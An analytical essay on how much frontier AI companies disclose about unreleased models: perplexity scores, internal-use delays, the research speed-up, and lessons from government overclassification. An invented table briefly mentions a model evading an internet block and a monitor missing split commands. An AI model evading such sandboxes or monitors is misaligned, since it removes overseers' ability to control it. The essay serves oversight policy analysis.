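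Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* explains that a model that narrows the choice to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10, and one that always predicts the right token with certainty has a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value. Over a longer text, the score depends on the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came up. If it gave one token 50% and the next 25%, that is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely options and then among four, and its perplexity is the geometric mean, √(2 × 4), or about 2.8.

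Pachocki reports the logarithm of the perplexity. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If he uses natural logarithms, as is standard, these are perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5. A newer model began to produce what he calls groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems at about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. He expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, a perplexity of about 2, but doesn't know what they will be and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them. The differences in score look tiny, and part of his argument is that no one could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

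The test text was a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, held out of training. Pachocki chose it because the company relies most on scores on this code. He admits that code is a poor guide to the general ability of early models such as GPT-2, which had seen little of it. The scores are for the base model, before any training beyond the first and largest stage.

The graph shows a steep improvement in 2026. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing and in a smaller part to automation, though he says AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. The graph reveals OpenAI's rate of progress, but he doesn't say which research produced the gains, how much computing each model took or what the AI contributed. He writes that even this disclosure gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the need for shared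 safety measures outweighs that disadvantage. He proposes that companies agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit and no date.

Many people who study AI risk welcomed OpenAI's perplexity figures. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* collected their reactions. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural thing to track and limit, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* suggested that OpenAI also had self-interested motives, such as staying in the news and making rivals follow its measure. OpenAI's motives could be mixed, but the figures are useful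 either way.

There are more serious doubts about the measure. Companies cut text into tokens differently, and larger pieces are harder to predict, so one company's score may look worse than another's even when its model isn't. OpenAI changed its way of cutting text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the graph doesn't correct for this. Microsoft avoided the comparison problem by using OpenAI's test set. Its MAI-2 Base model, which cuts text the same way as OpenAI's, scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that companies may in future need to measure surprise per byte of text, which doesn't depend on how they cut it. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and Google DeepMind researchers cited by PYMNTS say that a low score does not prove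 a model accurate.

Perplexity can also miss most of a company's progress. By thezvi's reading of the graph, the score hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from later stages of training, including the training that produced reasoning models. A government that relied on this number alone would have thought the company had stopped making progress. The score then improved sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and again for a later internal model. By disclosing the internal model's score, OpenAI showed that it had a better model in house, and roughly how much better on this measure, without revealing how to build it.

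OpenAI's disclosure put pressure on Anthropic. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, suspects that the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic contains equivalent scores, though he says he has no inside information. He argues that the scores can't be very sensitive commercially, since OpenAI published its own. That goes too far, because OpenAI said publishing them had a downside and did so anyway. But Anthropic said it redacted material that would show exactly what was driving the speed-up, and a curve of scores alone would not show that. Anthropic may have another reason to wait, one that is unrelated to theft and lasts only until 14 December. thezvi points out that the company had just sold shares to the public and was in a legally sensitive quiet period until that date. Publishing a new number during that period could invite lawsuits over why it wasn't in the prospectus.

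### Ten facts about an invented model

Suppose a company's staff have been using its unreleased model, Heron, for eight weeks. The table lists ten invented facts and, for each, the party that should be the first to hear it in full. The other overseers also hear anything the public hears.

| Fact | Who should know | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Heron exists, and staff began using it eight weeks ago | Public | A competent spy assumes as much, and nobody can ask about a model they have never heard of |
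| Heron completes 70% of a set of week-long programming tasks; the best model on sale completes 40% | Public | The gap shows how far public tests lag behind, and says nothing about how the company closed it |
| Heron broke into six of ten simulated company networks | Government | Officials can warn likely targets; the public needs to know that the skill exists, but not the techniques |
| Human experts check about a third of Heron's changes to training code | Public | The figure is embarrassing, but a rough one gives a thief hardly anything |
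| The share of chips used for training rose from 20% to 50% this month | Government | It reveals a new training run; the public can have it once the run is over |
| One monitor misses commands that Heron splits across several files | Evaluator | A skilled outsider can test the repair; publication can wait until it works |
| Heron once got round a block on internet access; staff stopped it that day and closed the gap | Public | The account no longer helps an attacker, and outsiders have no other way to learn of it |
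| The head of safety opposed giving Heron access to the training computers, and the chief executive overruled her | Board | Directors can reverse the decision, and staff may object less freely if every objection becomes news |
| Heron devised a training recipe that cut computing costs by 40% | Evaluator | It is strong evidence about how fast research will speed up, but rivals would learn that such a saving exists |
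| The steps of that recipe | Nobody beyond the staff who use it | This is what a thief wants most, and no overseer needs it to judge the risk |

Some of these choices are debatable. The safety chief's objection goes to the board because directors can act on it, but at a company whose chief executive controls the board, a government may be the better recipient. A security team could object that a dishonest employee could use the figure for human checks to estimate how likely tampering is to go unnoticed. Publishing a range instead of an exact number would address most of that concern.

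Facts can also give away more together than separately. A rival who knew both Heron's scores and the computing behind them could work out how efficient the company's methods had become, and infer that a saving like the 40% existed, without seeing the recipe. This is another reason to publish the scores but keep the chip figures out of the public report, and to have one person at the company check the whole list before any of it goes out.

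## Whether the largest capability gains could stay hidden

Heron's makers were willing to answer questions, but a more secretive company could leave its best model out of every report. Several researchers think such a company would have strong reasons to do so.

Some people argue that a company could make the largest jump in AI ability to date while the public, and perhaps the government, went on judging the field by the models on sale. They reason roughly that companies use new models themselves before selling them, and that once a model is good enough to speed up AI research, a company gains more by using it privately than by selling it, because the buyers include its competitors. In their view, private use also leaves few traces that outsiders can see, and if somebody asks about the model, the company can reply that discussing it would help thieves and rivals, an answer most people will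 accept.

In January 2025 METR argued that companies that develop models in secret and announce them only on release put people at risk without their knowledge or consent. It also conceded in a footnote that hiding a model gives "some degree of security through obscurity". That April, Stix and colleagues described the commercial motive for secrecy. In the same month Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, argued in the essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that secrecy would leave too few people to check a company's safety plan and give too much power to whoever controlled the system. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at nearly all mental work.

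In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo wrote with four co-authors, an invented company tells the public that a model is too dangerous to release, when it wants to keep the model for its own research. A story isn't evidence, and in this one a leak to a newspaper breaks the secrecy later the same year. But people inside the real companies accept part of the argument. McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, wrote in the statement carried by ETV Bharat that most research happens within the frontier companies, which makes it hard for outsiders and policymakers to tell how fast progress is accelerating.

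### How long companies keep models to themselves

The argument needs companies to use their models well before release. They do, but for very different lengths of time.

| Model | Time inside the company | Weakness of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, released 2023) | About six months | Rests on OpenAI's own account |
| Voice Engine, a speech generator (OpenAI, 2024) | More than a year, from late 2022 | A narrow model, and OpenAI held it back out of caution |
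| GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025) | At least three weeks | Covers only an outside tester's access |
| The mathematics-medal model (OpenAI, 2025) | Several months, by OpenAI's plan at the time | Start of internal use unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | Six weeks before the announcement | Most customers still had no access afterwards |
| "Model 2" (Anthropic, 2026) | More than three months, and still unreleased on 5 November | Counts from the end of training, though staff may have started earlier |

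Stix and colleagues took the figures for GPT-4 and Voice Engine from OpenAI's statements. The Indian Express reports the training dates for Model 2 (a codename Anthropic supplied to METR) and for Models 3 and 4, which finished training over the following three months.

The oldest case is also the least clear. Stix and colleagues cite an Anthropic employee's claim that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. In November 2026, METR listed an Anthropic model called "Unreleased 2022", which may be the same one. If so, outsiders waited four years for any information about it beyond an employee's remark.

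The gaps show no clear trend. Delaney and colleagues thought they had shortened since GPT-4, which fits Mythos Preview but not Model 2. The figures are also hard to compare, since some count from the first internal use and others from the end of training. A proper comparison would need the date when staff first used each model for real work, which companies rarely publish. Executives' talk of slowing down doesn't clarify the trend either. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's prospectus warns that the call by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

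### Whether a model is worth more kept than sold

AI researchers are scarce and expensive. Stix and colleagues imagine a company that replaces its researchers with its own model and goes from hundreds of them to the equivalent of tens of millions. The income from selling access to the model would be small compared with the value of that workforce. If being ahead also helps a company get further ahead, it has a reason to keep its best model off the market, where rivals could buy access to it.

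But a company can sell access to a model while its own researchers use it. Serving customers takes up computing power and helps any rivals among them, but it also brings in money to buy more chips. Withholding the model makes sense only if the extra research is worth more than that money, which depends on how much the model speeds up research.

The best public evidence on how companies weigh the choice is Mills's report for Axios of 24 November 2026, which draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They described an argument about whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some thought the companies should stop training new models entirely. According to these sources, both companies already had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale.

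The companies have at least discussed the step that the argument predicts, but for a different reason. The people Mills spoke to worried that nobody could control the models well enough to release them. Those who knew most about the consequences feared that executives would choose profit over safety by releasing the models. If they are right about their employers, companies still have a financial incentive to release. They may be wrong, since employees don't necessarily know how much executives value a model for use inside the company, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones.

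In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use, and that it might hold back even when that costs money. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. In the replies that Mills quotes, neither company disputes having much stronger models in house.

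Some of Mills's sources favour a compromise in which the strongest models stay inside the companies and customers benefit through products for business, science or mathematics. Business Today, summarising the same report, adds that researchers see risks even in internal testing and use. The compromise would also weaken a strong objection to the idea that large gains could stay hidden, which is that companies need sales. A company could sell a model's answers in a few fields while nobody outside could test what else it could do. A pharmaceutical firm that bought a list of promising molecules would learn little about whether the same model could design the next AI model.

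Some companies don't need sales for now. Stix and colleagues point to Safe Superintelligence, whose stated plan is to build a single product, a safe superintelligent AI. They infer that it will very likely keep every earlier system internal. The company still has to satisfy investors, but it can do that in private.

### What outsiders saw of Anthropic's speed-up

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in 2026 as before. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's estimate relied on scores from unreleased models. Without those scores, as thezvi notes, someone looking at the models on sale could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

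The unreleased models added a real but modest gain. Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the system card for a public model, Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR explained that its own figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The estimate from test scores rose to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which comfortably includes the published 1.7. People who read system cards closely were therefore not far wrong, though people who judged by the products they could use might have missed the acceleration altogether.

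A company's public wording can also hide the size of a gain. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

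Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its best estimate, so it was not a lie. But a reader would have taken it to mean that the company was well short of two, when Anthropic thought it might already have passed two. Anthropic justified its redactions to METR's later assessment by the risk of helping other developers. That risk is a reason to withhold an account of what causes the speed-up, but it hardly justifies omitting the caveat, from which rivals would have learned only that Anthropic was unsure of a number.

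### How much speed-up there is to hide

The argument is weaker if AI helps little with research, because companies then have less reason to keep their models to themselves. METR's figure of about two is the best available, but there are several reasons to doubt it.

METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the scores, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, making later growth look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do.

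Infobae adds that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that the baseline years may have been unusually slow. METR thinks the estimate could instead prove too low if AI takes over more research tasks. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

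Pachocki attributes only a minor part of OpenAI's progress to automation, whereas METR credits AI with most of the speed-up at Anthropic. Both could be right, since they describe different companies and Pachocki's measure covers only the first stage of training.

The size of the speedup affects how much a company gains by keeping a model private. Suppose a company uses a private model to speed up its research for a year while its rivals continue at the old pace. At twice the old speed, it ends the year a year further ahead. At 1.4 times, it gains about five months. Gaining a year might justify giving up a lot of sales, but gaining five months is much less tempting. Rivals also have models that speed up their research, so the actual gain would be smaller in both cases.

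### Why so much comes out anyway

Companies often publicise models they will not sell. Anthropic limited who could use Mythos Preview for security reasons, but did not hide what the model could do. OpenAI likewise publicised unreleased models' mathematical proofs in October 2026 and perplexity scores in November. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, praised the publication of the scores as "great and rare transparency".

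In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis on his own web page, without announcing it on social media. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he had messaged "Dario", apparently Amodei, to ask whether he could announce it. He wrote that "there was a constraint to respect" but did not explain it. He called the timing "horrible" and said that a cynical reading of it was false.

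The proof is computer code that lets software check each step, and a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was "98 or 99 percent certain" that it was right, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*, although outside checks had not finished. Alpöge, the employee who announced the result, did not say which version of Claude he had used, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Mills, a reporter, identified it a few days later as an unreleased research version.

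Publicised cases show that companies often disclose unreleased models, but not how often they stay silent. If companies have publicised five such models, the total could be five or fifty. The publicised cases are also unrepresentative. A company has more reason to announce a mathematical proof, which is harmless and flattering, than to announce that a model has become much better at designing its successor, which would alarm regulators and spur on competitors.

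Investors also give companies reasons both to disclose capability gains and to hide them. A company selling shares benefits from describing how much its models do, as Anthropic did in its prospectus, but news that staff can't control the models could lower the price. In premarket trading on the day Mills's report appeared, Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time, according to International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. One day's price movement doesn't show that the report caused the fall, but executives may well conclude that it did and say less next time.

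Companies can silence a press office more easily than their staff, and Mills's two dozen sources show that many people will talk when they are worried enough. But their claims were imprecise. They said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, and Mills's report gives no names or test scores for the unreleased ones. Outsiders can learn from such leaks that a gap exists, but not how big it is.

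A company could reduce leaks by letting fewer people use a model, but it would lose much of the benefit. METR heard at Anthropic that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, so a model needs many users to make a large difference. For now, this makes large gains harder to hide from outsiders. If models come to run most experiments by themselves, a company could get the same benefit with only a few dozen people knowing about the model.

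### How much a delay hides

Companies keep models internal for months. One way to estimate how much capability this hides is to use task length, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. If task length doubles every *d* months, an internal model that is *g* months ahead of the best public model can handle tasks 2^(*g*/*d*) times as long.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, cite a study in which the length of software and research tasks the best systems could complete rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. Tripling in seven months means doubling every 4.4 months, or roughly four, since the final figure was more than two hours. Delaney and Acharya, also writing in August 2025, used METR's slower estimate of about seven months. A two-month doubling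 time is speculative, and is roughly what would follow if growth in task length sped up in proportion to METR's estimate for Anthropic.

| Task length doubles every | Six-week lead | Six-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.1 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 4 months | 1.3 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 2 months | 1.6 times | 8 times | 64 times |

Suppose the best public model can do jobs that take a person ten hours. If the internal model is six months ahead, and the length of job that models can do doubles every four months, the internal model can do jobs of about 28 hours. If breaking into a certain kind of network takes an expert 20 hours, the public model will usually fail and the internal one will usually succeed, so even a modest gap can matter a lot for a particular danger. With a twelve-month lead and a two-month doubling time, the internal model could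 do 640-hour jobs, or about four months of full-time work.

An outsider who knows both the lead and the trend can do this calculation without inside information, but can't see a change of pace. Someone who assumes a doubling time of four months will expect a six-month lead to hide a factor of 2.8. If the pace inside the company has already doubled, the true factor is 8. For a twelve-month lead, the outsider would expect a factor of 8 when the true factor was 64. An overseer therefore gains most from learning early that progress has sped up, even if the company gives no details of the model.

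These numbers depend on several assumptions that could easily fail:

- **The pace.** METR thought a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible. Applied to a four-month doubling time, that range means that a six-month lead hides a factor of somewhere between 4 and 23. The sum also mixes one company's test scores with an industry-wide measure of task length.
- **Steady growth.** Abilities can arrive suddenly. Pachocki writes that OpenAI had posed open problems to its models for more than a year, and groundbreaking results came only after an upgrade to a better one. He thinks a similar avalanche in research on AI training is conceivable as soon as 2027. A short delay could then hide far more than the table suggests. A shortage of chips or ideas would have the opposite effect.
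- **The size of the lead.** The release gap usually understates it. If a company releases a model every three months, each one six weeks after staff start using it, the public is six weeks behind on release day but four and a half months behind just before the next release. At a four-month doubling time, the hidden factor rises from 1.3 to 2.2.
- **No rival with a similar model.** If a competitor starts selling an equally good model after four months, the public can see the ability by then, whoever got there first.
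- **The yardstick.** A model that handles jobs eight times as long is not eight times as useful or as dangerous. Researchers also measure task length on well-defined jobs, and real research contains many that are not.

### Which secrets could last

The argument is least plausible when it claims that a company could hide a great advance permanently. To hide one even for years, a company would have to give up the income from selling it, keep a growing number of employees quiet and hope that no rival matched it. OpenAI and Anthropic have not done anything like this with their recent models. An individual model can easily stay private for good, as "Unreleased 2022" nearly did, but it matters little once the public has something better. A company that has no customers and uses AI for most of its research could keep a secret much longer, and so could a government project. There is no public example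 of either, but that is weak evidence, since a successful secret would not be publicly known.

There is good evidence for delays of months, because they have already happened several times and the companies don't deny it. How serious a delay is depends on how fast models improve. When models double their task length every seven months, a six-week delay hides almost nothing. At the faster paces in the table, a six-month delay would give a company abilities that nobody outside had prepared for. Delaney and Acharya would use the delay to protect people, for instance by letting security firms find and repair software flaws with the new model before attackers can buy it. The company would have to tell those firms about the model first.

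The scale of a company's internal use could stay hidden longest, because releasing the model doesn't reveal it. Once a model is on sale, anyone can test how long a task it can complete. But customers can't find out how many copies the company runs for its own research, how long those copies work without a person checking, or how much of the next model they built. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some figures of this kind, but they chose which ones. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to get a rough answer for that one company. A company could therefore sell its best model to everyone and still hide its largest advantage, such as a million copies running internally.

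## When security claims shield institutions: state secrets and overclassification

A company that won't say how many copies of its model are doing its research can claim that disclosure would help thieves or rivals. Outsiders can't check that claim without the information the company is withholding. Governments have made similar claims about military secrets for much longer. Many of the documents they withheld are now public, so historians can compare what officials claimed with what the documents contained.

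Classification is a government's system for marking information as secret and limiting it to people with a security clearance and a need to know. In the United States the rules come mostly from presidential orders. Under the order Barack Obama signed in 2009, an official may mark a document Confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The official must be able to identify or describe that damage. The order forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, or to avoid embarrassment. Overclassification means marking information secret when its disclosure would do no real harm to security.

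The state secrets privilege is a rule of evidence that lets the US government keep information out of a lawsuit on security grounds, even if the other side can't prove its case without it.

### Why officials mark too much

Suppose an official thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a paragraph would help an enemy. She may lose her clearance and her career if she leaves it unmarked and the enemy uses it, but nothing happens to her if she marks it secret. The secrecy may harm other people, but they seldom complain because they never see the paragraph. She will therefore mark nearly everything, even if she has no wish to hide wrongdoing. Most marking takes even less thought, because staff copy the level from an earlier document on the same subject.

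The order allows penalties for overclassifying, but officials almost never face them. In 2010 prosecutors charged Thomas Drake, an official at the National Security Agency (NSA), with keeping secret documents at home. One was an email congratulating staff on a success. The agency had marked the email Secret, then declassified it soon after the indictment. J. William Leonard, who had run the government office that supervises classification, filed a complaint asking for sanctions against whoever had marked it. The office rejected his complaint.

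Nobody knows how much of what governments classify is overclassified. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told a House subcommittee that it was perhaps half, but this was her impression, not a measurement. A lawyer who prepares an AI company's safety report for publication has much the same incentives as an official who classifies documents, since few people lose their jobs for withholding too much.

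### The accident report in United States v. Reynolds

On 6 October 1948 a B-29 bomber took off in Georgia to test secret electronic equipment. An engine caught fire and the plane crashed near Waycross, killing nine of the thirteen people on board. The widows of the three civilian engineers who died sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members.

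The Air Force refused. Its secretary, Thomas Finletter, told the court that the plane had been on a highly secret mission. The service's chief lawyer swore that handing over the papers would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. The government offered to let the survivors testify instead. The trial judge, William Kirkpatrick, ordered the Air Force to give the papers to him alone, so that he could decide whether they contained secrets. When it refused again, he treated the government's negligence as proved and awarded the widows $225,000 in total. An appeals court agreed.

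In March 1953 the Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three, in the ruling that set out the modern form of the state secrets privilege. Only the government may claim the privilege, and the head of the department must do so formally after personally considering the matter. The judge must then decide whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military matters that ought to stay secret. The more a party needs the evidence, the harder the judge should press the government to justify its claim. But once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, no degree of need can outweigh them. The Court also held that a judge shouldn't automatically insist on reading the evidence, even alone in chambers. The justices ruled for the Air Force without reading the accident report, and the widows later settled for $170,000.

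The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s. In 2000 Judith Loether, who was seven weeks old when her father died in the crash, bought a copy from a business she found online that sold old accident reports. It contained no technical description of the secret equipment, but it did contain close to the best evidence the widows could have had. Investigators had found that the plane was unsafe to fly because mechanics had not fitted heat shields that the Air Force had ordered to prevent engine fires. Nobody had properly briefed the civilians on how to escape.

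The families asked the Supreme Court to reopen the case. It declined to hear them in 2003, so they sued in a lower court, claiming that the Air Force had deceived the justices. They lost on appeal in 2005 because they had to prove deliberate fraud, and the judges found that the sworn statements could be read as expressing an honest fear of revealing how the B-29 worked. In 2006, the Supreme Court refused to review that decision.

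The secrecy claim may have been sincere, since the B-29 carried atomic bombs in 1948 and an enemy would have liked to know its faults. But the Soviet Union already understood the aircraft well. Several B-29s had landed there during the war, and Soviet engineers had made a close copy that flew over Moscow in 1947. Kirkpatrick could have weighed both points in an afternoon. He might also have been able to give the widows the passages about heat shields and withhold the rest.

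Officials rarely write down an improper motive for secrecy, but one did in April 1947. Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had just taken over the US nuclear programme, instructed its staff to keep secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Doctors working for the programme injected eighteen people with plutonium, almost certainly without telling most of them what it was. The memo remained secret until the 1990s.

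In 1971, Erwin Griswold, the government's chief advocate before the Supreme Court, argued that newspapers should not publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions about Vietnam. He lost. In 1989 he wrote in the Washington Post that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication, and that the main concern of people who classify documents is "not with national security, but rather with governmental embarrassment of one sort or another". He may have missed harms that foreign governments did not disclose. The newspapers also never had the most delicate part, because Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the papers, had held back the volumes on peace negotiations.

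In 1997, a commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan described secrecy as a form of government regulation in which citizens can't see the rule or learn how officials apply it. It recommended that Congress pass a law to govern classification, with a limit of ten years unless an agency justified a longer period, but Congress never did. The commission's members also argued that overclassification weakens the protection of real secrets, because people stop taking the markings seriously.

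### The atomic bomb, a secret worth keeping

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the best case for deferring to security claims. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman was leading an inquiry into waste in war spending when his investigators noticed an enormous plant being built near Pasco, in Washington State. He telephoned Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, who told him that it was part of a very important secret development, and Truman agreed to leave it alone. When he asked again in 1944, Stimson refused to explain and complained in his diary that Truman was a nuisance.

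Stimson had good reason to protect the project. The United States was at war with Germany, where two chemists had discovered fission in 1938. A senator's public inquiry could have confirmed that the bomb was possible and revealed where the factories were. Truman's work was also the kind of oversight most likely to leak, because his committee's purpose was to publish its findings.

Despite the secrecy, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave Soviet intelligence detailed descriptions of the plutonium bomb, and at least two other people there also spied for Moscow. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was nearly a copy of the American one. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. The secrecy itself had also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped publishing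 on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

Supporters of secrecy can fairly say that the project protected the bomb from Germany and Japan, and that excluding Truman did the war effort no visible harm. Critics can reply that the project kept out a loyal senator but gave a clearance to Fuchs, a spy. Excluding Truman did nothing to stop Fuchs, who could have been checked more carefully without it. The exclusion also had a drawback that nobody could have foreseen in 1943. Truman became president in April 1945 without knowing what the project was, less than four months before the first bomb fell on Hiroshima.

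In 1944 the Manhattan Project's leaders briefed only seven congressional leaders, who then arranged the money without explaining it to their colleagues. There is no sign that any of the seven leaked. Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the government published the Smyth Report, a general account of the science, but kept the engineering secret. An AI company that publishes what its model can do but keeps its training methods private would be making a similar distinction.

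### How well the checks have worked

The Manhattan Project's briefings were improvised. Democracies have since built more regular ways to check secrets, with mixed results.

In Reynolds, the Supreme Court relied on a British wartime decision under which courts accepted a minister's secrecy claim without checking it. Britain's highest court abandoned that rule in 1968. Its judges read the disputed papers, which were reports on a trainee policeman, and ordered their release. In 1974 Congress gave American judges explicit power to read classified documents privately in lawsuits under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request government records, but judges still rarely overrule officials on security.

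Judges can learn a lot when they examine the evidence behind a secrecy claim. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, sued after the US government stopped her from flying in 2005, and the government invoked state secrets. After a trial held partly behind closed doors, the judge revealed in 2014 that an FBI agent had put her on the no-fly list by ticking the wrong boxes on a form.

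Delay can defeat a request even when nobody claims that security is at stake. In the Cato Institute's *Why Is President Trump's DOJ Protecting Biden's CBDC Plan?* (2026), a researcher says he asked in November 2022 for a legal analysis of a possible digital dollar. The Justice Department refused in 2025, and his lawsuit was dismissed the next year. This is only the plaintiff's account, but several generations of AI models would be replaced during a four-year wait.

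Inspectors general are watchdogs inside government departments who can read secret files without suing anyone. In 2004 the CIA's inspector general found that some interrogators had used methods their superiors had not authorised. The public saw a heavily redacted version of his report five years later. But the president can dismiss many inspectors general, and Donald Trump dismissed about seventeen in January 2025.

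**Briefings to a few legislators.** US presidents may limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight leaders of Congress. A smaller group is less likely to leak but also less able to act. After a restricted briefing on secret surveillance in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice president that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not judge the programme without consulting his staff, which he had no permission to do. He kept a sealed copy of the letter as proof that he had objected, and the programme continued in secret until a newspaper exposed it in 2005.

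In 1995 Bill Clinton ordered agencies to declassify most records automatically after 25 years, with exceptions. Agencies have since released more than a billion pages, and much of what historians know about past overclassification comes from releases of this kind. Automatic declassification works well for history, but it is too slow for people who need the information now. Loether, for example, found the accident report 47 years after her mother's case had ended.

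### The case for trusting officials

Defenders of the privilege argue that courts should defer to officials, who answer to an elected president, know what an adversary already has, and can see dangers that a judge can't. These arguments have some force. But a judge who reads a document can still defer to the officials' view of it, and can ask an expert with a security clearance for help. In Reynolds, the Supreme Court deferred without reading the documents the government had withheld.

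The argument for deferring to security claims is much weaker when companies make them. Executives may know more than any judge about their own models, but they can't be voted out, and they profit from the products whose faults they would be hiding.

A second argument is that harmless facts can combine into a harmful one, like tiles in a mosaic. American courts have accepted this since at least the 1970s, and it is sometimes true. In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland worked out much of a hydrogen bomb's design from interviews and unclassified sources. The government won a court order stopping a magazine from printing his article, but dropped the case when others published similar material.

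Officials can apply the mosaic argument to any fact, since any fact might help an adversary when combined with others. If they don't have to identify the other facts, nobody can refute them, and they can withhold anything. The argument is credible when officials name the facts and the conclusion an adversary would draw from them. The case against publishing both the test scores and the computing figures of the hypothetical model Heron meets this standard, and the remedy is to withhold one of the two.

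### Four questions to ask of a security claim

These cases suggest a short test.

| Question | What supports the claim | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Somebody who gains nothing by hiding mistakes | The people whose conduct the information would reveal |
| Does anyone independent see the material? | A judge, inspector or cleared expert reads it and can say that the claim is wrong | Outsiders get only a description |
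| Is the harm specific? | An account of who could do what with which fact | A general appeal to security or competition |
| When does the secrecy end? | A date, or an event such as the repair of a flaw | Never, or whenever the holder chooses |

The Air Force's secrecy claim in *United States v. Reynolds* did badly on all four criteria. The Manhattan Project did better because the harm from disclosure was obvious, a few legislators knew of the project, and much of the secrecy ended with the war. However, the people who ran it still decided whom to tell.

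A claim that fails the test may still be true, because officials may have explained it poorly. Failure is a reason to have someone independent read the material, but only sometimes a reason to publish it. The same questions apply to redactions by AI companies, whether the right to redact comes from a law or from a contract with an evaluator.

### The unpublished White House framework

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and security. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from the nonprofit's later lawsuit over the order's results, describes two separate testing provisions. One calls for a classified process to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The other calls for a voluntary framework, which the order does not designate as classified. Under the framework, developers would first give the government up to 30 days of exclusive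 access to such a model, and selected "trusted partners" could then use it early.

Officials finished the framework at the start of August and decided not to publish it. One of them told reporters that the fact that something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone. Companies in the process could see the details. According to the AI Now Institute, these companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia.

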